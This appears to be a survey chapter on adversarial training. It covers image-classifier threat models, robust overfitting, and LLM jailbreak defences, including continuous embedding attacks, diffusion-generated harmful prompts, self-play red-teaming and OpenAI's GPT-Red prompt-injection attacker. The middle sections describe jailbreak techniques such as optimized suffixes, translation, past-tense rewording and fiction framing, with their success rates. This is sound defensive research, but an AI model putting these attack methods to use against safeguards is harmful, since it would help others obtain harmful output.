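Training against a strong attack prevents the collapse that training against a weak one-step attack can cause, but the model mainly learns to resist the kind of change that the strong attack makes. A classifier trained on small changes to every pixel may still fail when an attacker changes a few pixels by a large amount. A language model may refuse a harmful request with an optimized suffix but answer the same request in another language.

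### Threat models that conflict

For pictures, the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 threat models overlap only partly. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 each. That change has a Euclidean length of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74, which is above a common ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But an ℓ2 attacker can change a single colour value by 0.5, about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. Training against only one of these attacks therefore leaves out some of the changes that the other can make.

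In the artificial problem of Tsipras and colleagues, the first feature has the right sign for 95% of inputs, and the average of the 10,000 weak features has the right sign for 99.9%. The ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 0.06, as before. A second attacker, with an ℓ2 budget of 2, can turn the first feature from +1 into −1. If this attacker spreads the change over the weak features instead, their average moves by only 2/√10,000 = 0.02, too little to change its sign for most inputs.

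| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Under the ℓ∞ attack | Under the ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the first feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Uses the average of the others | 99.9% | 0.1% | 84% |

Each classifier resists one attack and fails completely, or almost completely, under the other. No classifier can resist both. When the first feature of a class +1 input is correct, the ℓ∞ attacker leaves it at +1 and makes the weak features look like class −1. When the first feature of a class −1 input is correct, the ℓ2 attacker changes it to +1, and the weak features already look like class −1. The two results are indistinguishable, so any classifier must give them the same label. An attacker who can choose either method therefore wins on at least half of the inputs whose first feature is correct, and robust accuracy can't exceed 52.5%.

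To resist both attacks, a classifier would need a feature that neither attacker can change. If the data had such a feature but it predicted the correct label only 80% of the time, a classifier that relied on it alone would have 80% clean accuracy. Each threat model that a developer adds to training can rule out more features and lower clean accuracy further.

A developer who needs protection against several threat models $S_1, S_2, \dots$ can run all the attacks on each picture and train on the most damaging result:

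$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k}\,\max_{\delta\in S_k} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

An alternative is to train on the average of the losses, but good results under some attacks can then offset a bad result under another. Both versions use computing time to run every attack on every batch.

### Edits and insertions in text

Attacks don't always conflict as badly as in that example. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies models that score text, such as rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and reward models, which rate a language model's answers. Failure is easy to define for these models, because an irrelevant passage should never rank first and adding an unrelated sentence to a good passage should never raise its score.

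In one experiment, separate rerankers were trained against different attacks, and each was tested against all of them. One attack swaps words one at a time, using gradients to choose them. Another inserts an unrelated sentence. The table shows the average number of swaps the word-swapping attack needed, counting failed attacks as 512, and how often the inserted sentence raised a passage's score.

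| Training attack | Swaps needed | Insertions that succeeded | Ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Word swaps | 178 | 21.8% | 61.5 |
| Shifted embeddings | 76 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Inserted text | 52 | 0.2% | 61.9 |
| Combination | 151 | 0.3% | 62.4 |

Training on word swaps nearly tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed but gave no protection against insertions. Training on insertions almost eliminated successful insertions but made swaps slightly easier. Training on both, along with simple spelling and word-order changes, protected against each attack almost as well as the best model trained on a single type of attack, with no loss of ranking quality.

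How far robustness transfers also depends on the model. In reward models, training on insertions raised the number of word swaps an attack needed from 94 to 142, more than training on shifted embeddings did. Combined training lowered the reward models' accuracy from 63.3% to 62.9%. Even combined training only slowed attackers, and word-swap attacks on the reranker still succeeded 94.5% of the time when allowed up to 512 rounds of edits.

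### Training a language model on shifted embeddings

Continuous adversarial training, the method of Xhonneux and colleagues, repeatedly moves the shift $\delta_i$ of each token's embedding in the direction that makes a harmful answer $h$ to the request $x$ more probable:

$$\delta_i \leftarrow \delta_i + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log p_\theta(h\mid x+\delta)\big)$$

Xhonneux and colleagues took ten such steps and capped each shift at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding, depending on the model.

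The loss used in the weight update that follows has one term that falls as a refusal becomes more likely and another that falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely. Only the second can fall without limit. Suppose the model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.001. Raising the refusal to 0.99 lowers the loss by log(0.99/0.9), about 0.1. Lowering the harmful answer to 0.000001 lowers it by log(1000), about 6.9, although that answer was already very unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set a cut-off for each term, beyond which further progress barely changes the loss. Hu and colleagues later removed the cut-offs because the models became more robust without them.

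Each attack on the embeddings needs 20 passes through the network, compared with 2,570 for the suffix search in R2D2, an earlier training method that used real tokens. Over a whole training run, R2D2 needed 299 times as much computation.

Training a model against shifts that nobody could type also helps protect it against attacks that use real text. An attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 10% of the time against a continuously trained version of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 40% of the time against the R2D2 version. The gain comes from the shifts, since fine-tuning another model with a similar loss but no attack did not make it more robust. But the rewriting attack still succeeded often against two other models that Xhonneux and colleagues trained, and they tested only 40 harmful requests.

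They also noticed a weakness that a better search for shifts might not fix. The training requests were mostly phrased as commands. The trained models and the R2D2 model tended to refuse commands but answer the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether or not the content was harmful.

### Poor search and poor coverage

Hu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a trained model can remain vulnerable. Ideally, training would minimize the worst-case loss averaged over all prompts that could lead to a harmful answer. In practice, training uses whatever the attack finds instead of the exact worst case, and a fixed data set instead of the full range of prompts. A better search for δ reduces the first error but not the second. A translated request, or one reworded in the past tense, may be too far from every prompt in the data set for any small shift of a training prompt to reach it.

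This also explains why some attacks work on many models and others on only one. A suffix optimized against a single model exploits quirks of that model's weights. A natural-sounding prompt that tends to precede a harmful answer in ordinary text will probably work on any model trained on similar text.

Hu and colleagues found such prompts using a diffusion language model, which writes text by filling in blanks in any order. This lets it start with an answer and fill in a prompt that fits, whereas an ordinary language model continues a prompt. For each type of harmful behaviour, they fixed a harmful answer, generated 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that worked best on the model they wanted to protect. They then ran continuous adversarial training on the resulting 1,600 prompts.

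They tested Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 100 harmful behaviours with five attacks. These were a search for suffixes, rewriting by another language model, 1,000 random alterations of the text, 1,000 attempts with the unaltered request, and prompts from the diffusion model. In the last column, a behaviour counts as broken if any attack succeeded.

| Training | Suffix search | Rewriting | Random changes | Repeated attempts | Diffusion prompts | Any of the five |
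|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous training | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Suffixes and shifts (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts and shifts | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The model with continuous training looks almost secure when tested only with the suffix search, which has a 4% success rate, but diffusion prompts break 88% of the behaviours. A model trained on diffusion prompts without shifted embeddings resists most diffusion prompts, but random changes break 88% of the behaviours. With both kinds of training, the share of behaviours that at least one attack can break falls to 36%, and the model answers as many harmless requests as it does after continuous training alone. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, that share is 18% with both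 kinds of training and 93% with continuous training alone.

Hu's method trains on prompts from the same generator family as the diffusion prompts, the strongest attack in the test, which makes the comparison less fair. The share of behaviours that at least one of several attacks can break lies between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. The other four attacks together would therefore break between 13% and 17% of behaviours after continuous training, and between 8% and 18% after the combined method. This means the drop from 88% to 36% depends on the attack that resembles the new training data. None of the five attacks tests translation or past-tense wording, the two examples that motivated the method.

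The prompts seem to capture something more general than one generator's patterns, because they also worked on other models far more often than suffixes did. Their quality matters as well as their number. In a separate comparison of models that answered harmless requests at equal rates, the model trained on the 16 best prompts for each behaviour resisted 78% of diffusion attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 worst prompts and 46% for a single good one.

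Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds $M$ in size and the total variation distance between the distributions of generated and real prompts is at most $\varepsilon$, the average losses on the two differ by at most $2M\varepsilon$. They don't measure $\varepsilon$ for their generator, so the theorem doesn't show how much of the range of real prompts the training covers.

### Why learned attackers repeat themselves

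A language model that learns to attack could find new kinds of attack as the defender improves. In self-play, the attacker and the defender train together. The attacker writes a prompt for a given goal, the defender responds, and a judge decides who won. Reinforcement learning then makes each side's successful behaviour more likely.

The difficulty is that an attacker earns most by repeating whatever works best. Many researchers train attackers with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same goal. If attack $i$ receives reward $r_i$, and the group has mean reward $\bar r$ and standard deviation σ, training weights the attempt by

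$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Suppose an attacker writes 16 attacks, of which 12 present the request as fiction and 4 do something else. Nine of the fictional attacks and two of the others succeed. Each success has a weight of 0.67 and each failure −1.48. The weights add up to about +1.6 for the fictional attacks and about −1.6 for the others, so the update makes fiction more common and everything else rarer, even though half of the other attacks worked.

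The defender should eventually learn to resist the attacker's main strategy, and the attacker would then have to change. But the attacker can return to an earlier strategy only if it still tries it occasionally. Once a strategy makes up one attack in a thousand, about 98% of groups of 16 attacks contain no example of it, so the attacker rarely gets the chance to learn that it would work again.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found that attacks were more varied when the defender changed during training. Their method, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. When an attacker was trained alone against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks fell under a single tactic out of 35, while with self-play no tactic exceeded 30%. The attacker also rewrote harmless requests and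 won if the defender refused them, so the defender could not win by refusing everything.

They prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour, the defender responds safely to every prompt. A refusal always scores zero, so if some prompt produced an answer with a negative score, the attacker would use that prompt and the defender would do better to refuse it. The game therefore wouldn't be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the judge's scores, and practical training doesn't reach the equilibrium. Across the three models tested, self-play only reduced the success rate of an attack that spreads its request over several turns of conversation from 76–88% to 62–80%.

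In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a separate attacker and defender with GRPO. The attacker settled on a few framings, mostly requests for help with a crime novel or thriller. The researchers tried two methods that keep the choice of words more random. The first made the attacks somewhat more varied, mostly in wording, but reduced their success rate from 84% to 73%. The second left the success rate and almost everything else unchanged. The researchers suggest rewarding new strategies directly but didn't test this.

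Their defender improved most against attacks that resembled the training attacks. The next table gives attack success rates against defenders that all started from Qwen2.5-7B. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are standard collections of harmful prompts, and DAN consists of jailbreaks that users shared online. AdvGame is another method that trains two separate models.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
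|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% |
| GRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% |
| GRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

A larger attacker produced a more robust defender, although the improvement on DAN was small. When the attacker had no head start, the average success rate of WildJailbreak attacks rose from 22% to 32%, with wide variation between runs, because the defender could win early on by resisting weak attacks.

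The figures in the Self-RedTeam row are uncertain. Bullwinkel and colleagues took them from the AdvGame paper, but Liu and colleagues report 48.9% on WildJailbreak and 22.2% on DAN for their own version of the same model. At 22.2%, Self-RedTeam would be slightly better on DAN than either GRPO defender.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the narrowing with a different defender and several safeguards against unstable training. Tava converted each attack into an embedding and measured the average distance $d_b$ between attacks with the same goal $b$. The share of diversity that remains after $u$ updates is

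$$\frac{\sum_b d_b(u)}{\sum_b d_b(0)}$$

A run counted as narrowed if the whole 95% confidence interval for this share was below 0.75 while the attacks remained effective. No run met the criterion after four or eight rounds, and in two of the three runs diversity rose at first. All three met it after 12 rounds, with shares of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. By then, the attacker achieved between 58% and 85% of goals at the first attempt, up from at most 4%.

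The result reproduces the narrowing but leaves its size and cause uncertain. Tava decided when to stop after seeing measurements below the threshold, which makes the confidence intervals too optimistic. The attacks also grew longer, and even before training, longer attacks tended to be closer together in the embedding space. Among attacks of similar length, the remaining share was 0.68 to 0.72, with confidence intervals extending above 0.75. The collapse was also incomplete. In one run, fiction and other hypothetical framings made up 79% of the final successes, but in another, four strategies each made up 17% to 32%. Without a run against a fixed defender, nobody can tell whether training the two models together helped cause the narrowing or slowed it down.

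Self-play therefore doesn't guarantee variety. In Liu's experiments, the version that didn't let the models reason before acting had the least varied attacks, even though the defender was changing. Liu's attacker also received thousands of different requests and a reward for keeping their original meaning. These differences, or the different learning algorithm, could explain why Liu's attacker stayed more varied than the two trained with GRPO, but no experiment has tested them separately. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect that the narrow attacks caused the defender's weakness on DAN, but no one has shown this.

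### Many defenders for one attacker

OpenAI used self-play on a much larger scale to train GPT-Red, an attacker that specializes in prompt injection. Training started from GPT-5.5 and took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. In each round, GPT-Red could alter one piece of outside content the defender would read, such as an email or a search result. It could test drafts on the defender before submitting a final attack, and it received no reward if the attack changed something a real attacker couldn't reach.

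In OpenAI's early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained the attacker against many defenders with different strengths, so that no one strategy would work on all of them. In a test with nine fixed defenders, the attacks that worked on one didn't always work on the others, which suggests the attacker had learned to look for each model's weaknesses. OpenAI gives no measure of attack diversity for the single-defender runs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

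The attacker also has to keep learning. In a smaller experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that trained alongside the defender. The defender trained with the third attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks kept out of training. Attackers trained against fixed defenders learned to beat them but did worse against new ones.

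OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. To test whether the model had learned more than the particular attacks it saw, the company trained it on the weaker half of a set of attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back all software work and one data set from each type of task.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Stronger attacks, unused data sets and software tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every test and up to 89% |
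| New GPT-Red attacks in scenarios from a 2025 public competition | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Human attacks from the same competition, replayed | None succeeded |
| GPT-Red attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The software tasks are the best evidence of broad protection, because GPT-5.6 wasn't trained on any attacks in that field. Comparing GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.1 is less informative about GPT-Red's effect, since the two models differ in many other ways and OpenAI doesn't report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. Scoring errors in the tests also kept any model from reaching 100% on every measure.

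### Testing with attacks from elsewhere

A developer who uses the same attacker for training and testing can overestimate a model's robustness. If the attacker never tries an approach, the model doesn't learn to resist it and the test doesn't include it. The figure of less than 4% for GPT-5.6 has this weakness because GPT-Red produced both the training and test attacks. The test conditions partly offset the weakness, since GPT-Red had repeated access to the model without the other protections used in OpenAI's products.

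The people who wrote the competition's attacks had no part in the training, so their attacks can include ideas that GPT-Red lacks. But they wrote them in 2025 for other models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6. Replaying these attacks shows that old attacks no longer work, which is easier to achieve than resisting people who can study the finished model. OpenAI found that GPT-Red beat human attackers in the competition's scenarios, but warns that people may find scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red misses.

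A more demanding test keeps at least one whole family of attacks out of training, including prompts from the same generator, and gives human testers access to the finished model. For each harmful request or task, the tester should record whether any attack succeeded, because an average over attacks can hide the weakness a real attacker would use. In the Llama3-8B experiment, the five attacks' success rates averaged 21% after continuous training, but an attacker who could choose among the five would succeed on 88% of the behaviours.

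## Deciding when to stop training

Too much adversarial training can make a model less robust, even when training and testing use the same strong attack. In this problem, called robust overfitting, robust accuracy on new pictures peaks partway through training and then declines. Ordinary classifiers rarely have a similar problem, so developers are used to training for as long as their budget allows and keeping the final weights. In adversarial training, it is safer to save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after every epoch (a pass through the training data) and keep the one that does best on held-out pictures.

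### Best and last checkpoints

Rice and colleagues trained more than 75 networks, most of them with a ten-step PGD attack, and measured clean and robust accuracy on the test set throughout training. In the table, "best" refers to the checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, and "last" refers to the average over the final five epochs.

| Data set and attack | Clean, best | Clean, last | Robust, best | Robust, last |
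|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 89.8% | 90.0% | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 86.1% | 86.6% | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 88.7% | 89.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 52.7% | 54.1% | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 62.5% | 60.1% | 43.2% | 37.5% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 63.0% | 49.5% | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In the CIFAR-10 run with the ℓ∞ attack, the robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) rose from 43.2% shortly after epoch 100 to 51.4% when training ended at epoch 200. Clean accuracy rose by half a point over the same period, so a developer watching only clean accuracy would have had a reason to continue training.

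For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues further trained robust networks released by other researchers, using a low learning rate. Under the ℓ∞ attack, robust error first fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to 85.5%. Here clean accuracy also fell, by more than 13 points. Both figures fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch, so the size of these changes is less certain than on CIFAR-10.

A larger network also loses robust accuracy when training runs too long. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its best robust accuracy from 56.8% to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy from 48.6% to 51.2%, which still leaves a drop of 7 points between the best and final values.

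### The first drop in the learning rate

The learning rate sets the size of each weight update. In the CIFAR-10 runs, Rice and colleagues started it at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy jumped right after the first reduction in the learning rate but soon began to fall. A plausible reason is that large updates keep disrupting whatever the network has fitted to individual pictures. Smaller updates may at first improve the network's general rules and then let it fit details of the training set.

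The SVHN runs suggest that robust overfitting depends more on a low learning rate than on a drop in the rate. They started at 0.01, which the CIFAR-10 runs reached only at epoch 100, and robust overfitting began before any drop.

Rice and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate gradually, whether in many small steps, linearly or along a cosine curve. Robust overfitting still occurred, and the best checkpoints were worse than with one sudden drop. Moving the drop earlier, to between epochs 60 and 90, changed the best robust accuracy by less than a point. The rate after the drop mattered more. Dropping to 0.006 instead of 0.01 raised the best robust accuracy by 0.7 points, while dropping to 0.05 lowered it by 2.6.

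A short schedule can avoid the decline. In FGSM training with random starts, a 50-epoch run whose learning rate rose and then fell to zero ended at 46.8% robust accuracy, slightly above the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run. But the number of epochs has to be right, because a shorter run ends before the network has learned enough and a longer one overfits.

### Early stopping compared with newer methods

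Robust overfitting distorted comparisons between training methods. TRADES had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a clear advance over plain PGD training. But when Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best checkpoint, the same type of network reached 57.7% under the same attack. The published TRADES code already included early stopping, since it stops after 76 epochs, one epoch after the first learning-rate drop. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. A fair comparison therefore needs the best checkpoint of each method.

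Rice and colleagues then tested common remedies for ordinary overfitting on a ResNet-18. Early stopping alone gave 53.1% robust accuracy. Without early stopping, Cutout, which blanks out a square of each picture, ended at 51.2%. Mixup, which blends pairs of pictures and their labels, ended at 50.9%, and the better-documented of two penalties on large weights ended at 47.0%. Stronger penalties stopped the overfitting, but only by preventing the network from fitting the data well. Even at their best checkpoints, none of these remedies beat early stopping by more than 0.6 points.

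### Choosing the checkpoint without the test set

Rice and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the checkpoints for the "best" figures in the first table. This makes the test set part of the training procedure. The highest of 200 test scores is partly due to luck, so it tends to overstate how well the model will do on new pictures.

Choosing the checkpoint on held-out validation pictures avoids the bias of choosing it on the test set. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 pictures from the CIFAR-10 training set for this purpose. The checkpoint they chose scored 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the one chosen on the test set. The bias was therefore small in this case, but validation has almost no drawbacks and gives an unbiased test score.

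A robust accuracy near 53%, measured on 1,000 pictures, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. That is small enough to detect an 8-point decline but too large to rank neighbouring checkpoints reliably.

### Labels that are too certain

Several research groups have tried to explain what the network learns after its peak. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, began by showing that networks have ample capacity to memorize attacked pictures. They gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels, so that there was no general rule to learn. TRADES still reached almost 100% accuracy on the training pictures under attack. Plain PGD training failed because its gradients were unstable, but it succeeded when the researchers began with clean pictures and gradually shifted the weight to attacked ones.

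Dong and colleagues blame robust overfitting on one-hot labels, which assign 100% probability to one class and none to the others. Some pictures lie close to the boundary between two classes, and an attack pushes them closer to it or across it. A network trained to be fully certain about such a picture can fit the label only by memorizing the picture.

As evidence, they report that robust overfitting doesn't occur when the perturbation budget is small, and that two independently trained networks largely agree on which training pictures have a high loss under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Both findings fit the explanation, but neither is a test of it. The agreement suggests that some pictures are hard for networks in general, but it doesn't show that memorizing them reduces robustness.

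Their remedy, temporal ensembling, comes closer to a test. It keeps a running average $\hat p$ of the network's past predictions for each clean picture $x$ and adds a penalty when the prediction for the attacked picture $x'$ moves away from it:

$$L(f(x'),y)+w\,\lVert f(x')-\hat p\,\rVert^2$$

Suppose $\hat p$ is 60% cat and 40% dog, and the label is cat. Without the penalty, the loss keeps falling until the network predicts 100% cat. With Dong and colleagues' weight of $w$ = 30, the loss is lowest when the network predicts about 61% cat. The average can still change as training goes on, but a hard picture no longer makes the network go straight to 100%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty cut the decline in accuracy under PGD-10 from 7.7 points to 1.0.

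### Removing easy or hard pictures

In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion, that pictures with a small loss cause robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and left out pictures whose loss fell within chosen ranges. Leaving out small-loss pictures from the start prevented robust overfitting, while leaving out large-loss pictures from around epoch 100 did not. Pictures whose loss had become small only after the learning rate dropped were the most harmful.

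The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a picture's loss changes during training. A hard picture's loss is large until the network memorizes it, and small afterwards. The pictures whose loss shrank after the drop may include many that Dong and colleagues would call hard.

Removing small-loss pictures also keeps the network from fitting any picture closely, because a picture stops influencing the weights once its loss falls into the excluded range. The experiment therefore shows that close fitting is necessary for robust overfitting, but not which pictures cause it. The other experiment is more informative on that question. Removing the very hardest pictures didn't prevent robust overfitting, which suggests that they aren't the whole cause.

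Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, looked for pictures that a given type of network never learns to classify robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, using six methods with ten random starts each, and examined every network at its peak. All 60 got the same 5,217 of the 50,000 training pictures wrong and the same 21,899 right. The number that every network of a given architecture got wrong ranged from 8,979 for the small MobileNet-V2 to 1,559 for WideResNet-34-10, so these pictures are not simply mislabelled or unreadable.

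Lee and Chung then built training sets from the pictures that every ResNet-18 got right and replaced up to 20% of them with pictures that every ResNet-18 got wrong. The more they replaced, the more PGD training overfitted. This is causal evidence because they changed the data themselves. But their training sets left out the roughly 23,000 pictures of intermediate difficulty. When Yu removed large-loss pictures, many of the intermediate ones may have remained, which would explain why overfitting continued.

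### Features that classes share

According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, a network learns features shared by several classes early in training and drops them later because they raise the score of a wrong class. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, but not from each other.

A simplified calculation shows why the incentive to use them fades. A network turns class scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose a training picture of a car gets a score of 4 for car, 2 for truck and 0 for each of the other eight classes, and that wheels contribute 2 points to both car and truck. The probability of car is 78%, but would be 45% without the wheels. Now suppose the network has found other ways to rule out the eight classes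 in this picture and gives each a score of −5. The probability of car is then 88% with the wheels and 87.5% without them. The wheels now barely help with this picture, although they would still help with new ones.

The paper measures how much classes share features by computing how strongly each internal feature contributes to each class's score on attacked test pictures, then adding up the similarities between classes. The total fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. The two checkpoints differed little when the network was trained on another network's softer labels.

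This evidence is only correlational, and the correlation is loose. At epoch 10, the network had a sharing score of 16.7 and a robust accuracy of 36.9%. The last checkpoint used shared features less than the network did at epoch 10, but was more robust. The paper also proves that, in a simple linear model with three classes, training against a large enough budget discards shared features even though they help robust classification. No experiment changed how much a real network uses shared features while holding everything else fixed.

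### Memorizing a small region around each picture

Theory can explain why a network keeps its clean accuracy while it memorizes. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, describe a classifier that follows two rules:

$$f(x)=\begin{cases} y_i & \text{if } x \text{ is within } \varepsilon \text{ of training picture } x_i\\ f_{\text{clean}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

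Here $f_{\text{clean}}$ is an accurate ordinary classifier that an attack can fool. The combined classifier resists every attack on its training pictures, because every attacked version lies in a region with a fixed answer. A new picture usually lies outside these regions. The combined classifier gets the picture right if nobody attacks it, but an attacker can fool the classifier as easily as $f_{\text{clean}}$.

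For $N$ training pictures with $D$ values each, a network needs only about $N \times D$ extra parameters to do this, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the worst case, a truly robust classifier needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with $D$. For CIFAR-10, $N \times D$ is 154 million, but this is an upper limit, and real networks need fewer. *Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that WideResNet-34-10, which has about 46 million parameters, reached 99.6% robust accuracy on its training pictures and 50.1% on test pictures.

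Li and Li also followed the training of a small two-layer network on artificial data. Each input contains one patch with a signal that indicates the class, and other patches with random noise. The network first learns part of the signal, then stops making progress on it because the attack removes almost all of the signal. It then lowers its loss by memorizing the noise in each training example. In a simulation with 20 training examples, the network ended with robust accuracy of 100% on the training set and 17.5% on the test set, where its clean accuracy was 98.5%.

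This explains the gap between training and test robustness but not the decline after the peak, since the network keeps the part of the signal it learned. Lee and Chung's theory offers a possible reason for the decline. In their model, some examples carry a signal that the network can't represent, so it memorizes their noise instead. An attacker can then add the memorized noise to a new picture and override the signal the network did learn. Their proof restricts the training attack to changing the signal but gives the test attack more freedom. In the experiments on real pictures, robustness declines even though both attacks have the same constraints, so the theorem describes a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it occurs there.

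### When overfitting is harmless

Fitting the training data perfectly doesn't always hurt robustness. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analyse a simplified transformer on similar data, with one signal patch and several noise patches. Let SNR be the length of the signal μ divided by the typical length of the noise, and τ the attack's budget for each patch. If $N\cdot\text{SNR}^2$ exceeds a certain constant and τ is small compared with the signal, training brings the loss under attack close to zero and the robust test error is at most

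$$\exp\left(-C\,d\,\text{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\lVert\mu\rVert}\Big)^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the dimension of a patch and $C$ is a constant. The condition on $N$ means that halving the signal-to-noise ratio requires four times as many examples.

The guarantee weakens as the attack size τ approaches the signal size $\lVert\mu\rVert$, and once τ reaches $\lVert\mu\rVert$, no classifier can have a robust error below 25%. This agrees with Li and Li's result, because they assume an attack that removes nearly the whole signal. At moderate attack budgets, the transformer's attention weights, which decide how much each patch counts, barely change during training. The model then behaves like a linear classifier that needs cleaner data and more training.

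The experiments by Zhang, Ding and colleagues support the condition, but most are far from practical training. The synthetic tests used at most 22 training examples and a budget of 5% of the signal's length, and the tests on real images added artificial noise. These experiments don't show that vision transformers in general avoid robust overfitting. In the study of cross-class features, a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10 also lost shared features between its best and last checkpoints.

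### Which explanations are compatible

Dong and colleagues, Lee and Chung, and Li and Li give compatible accounts, in which a network memorizes training pictures it can't handle with general rules. The loss of shared features may be the same change described differently, because memorized details reduce the need for general features, or it may be a separate cause. Existing measurements aren't enough to tell which. Researchers still disagree about which pictures matter. Lee and Chung's experiment points to the hardest ones, but Yu's suggests that overfitting continues without them.

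Robust overfitting is absent at small attack budgets. Several papers cite this in support of their own explanation, but it doesn't help to choose between the explanations because it fits all of them. With a weak attack, one-hot labels are more appropriate, shared features are safer to use, and fewer images are too hard to learn.

At very large perturbation budgets, the decline in robust accuracy shrinks again in percentage points but hardly changes as a share of peak robust accuracy. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports declines of 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255, and attributes the smaller declines to the network learning fewer shared features in the first place. But the peaks are also lower at larger budgets, and the declines are 11%, 12% and 10% of them. The smaller declines therefore need little explanation and are a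 weak reason to consider very large budgets more useful.

### Remedies compared with early stopping

Most later remedies soften the labels or keep the weights from fitting the training data too closely. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The last row comes from Yu and colleagues, and the others from Dong and colleagues.

| Training method | Clean, best | Clean, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
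|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 83.8% | 84.8% | 47.7% | 41.8% |
| Label smoothing | 82.7% | 85.2% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Self-adaptive training | 82.8% | 81.9% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.4% | 82.8% | 50.6% | 49.6% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 84.8% | 85.3% | 50.4% | 49.8% |
| Weight perturbation | – | – | 50.7% | 50.3% |

Comparing last checkpoints overstates how much the remedies help. Temporal ensembling ends 7.8 points above plain training in robust accuracy, but early stopping alone provides 5.9 of those points. At the best checkpoints, the remedies in Dong's comparison add 1.3 to 2.9 points. Temporal ensembling lowers clean accuracy by 1.4 points, while distillation with weight averaging raises it by 1.1. That combination is therefore the most attractive option for a team that needs both clean and robust accuracy, although the comparison doesn't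 show how much the averaging contributes.

Label smoothing makes every label less certain by the same small amount, and robust accuracy still falls by 4.6 points. Self-adaptive training and temporal ensembling build their targets partly from the network's own past predictions, so the targets are less certain for hard pictures than for easy ones. Robust accuracy falls much less with these two methods, which fits the idea that overconfident labels on hard pictures cause the decline.

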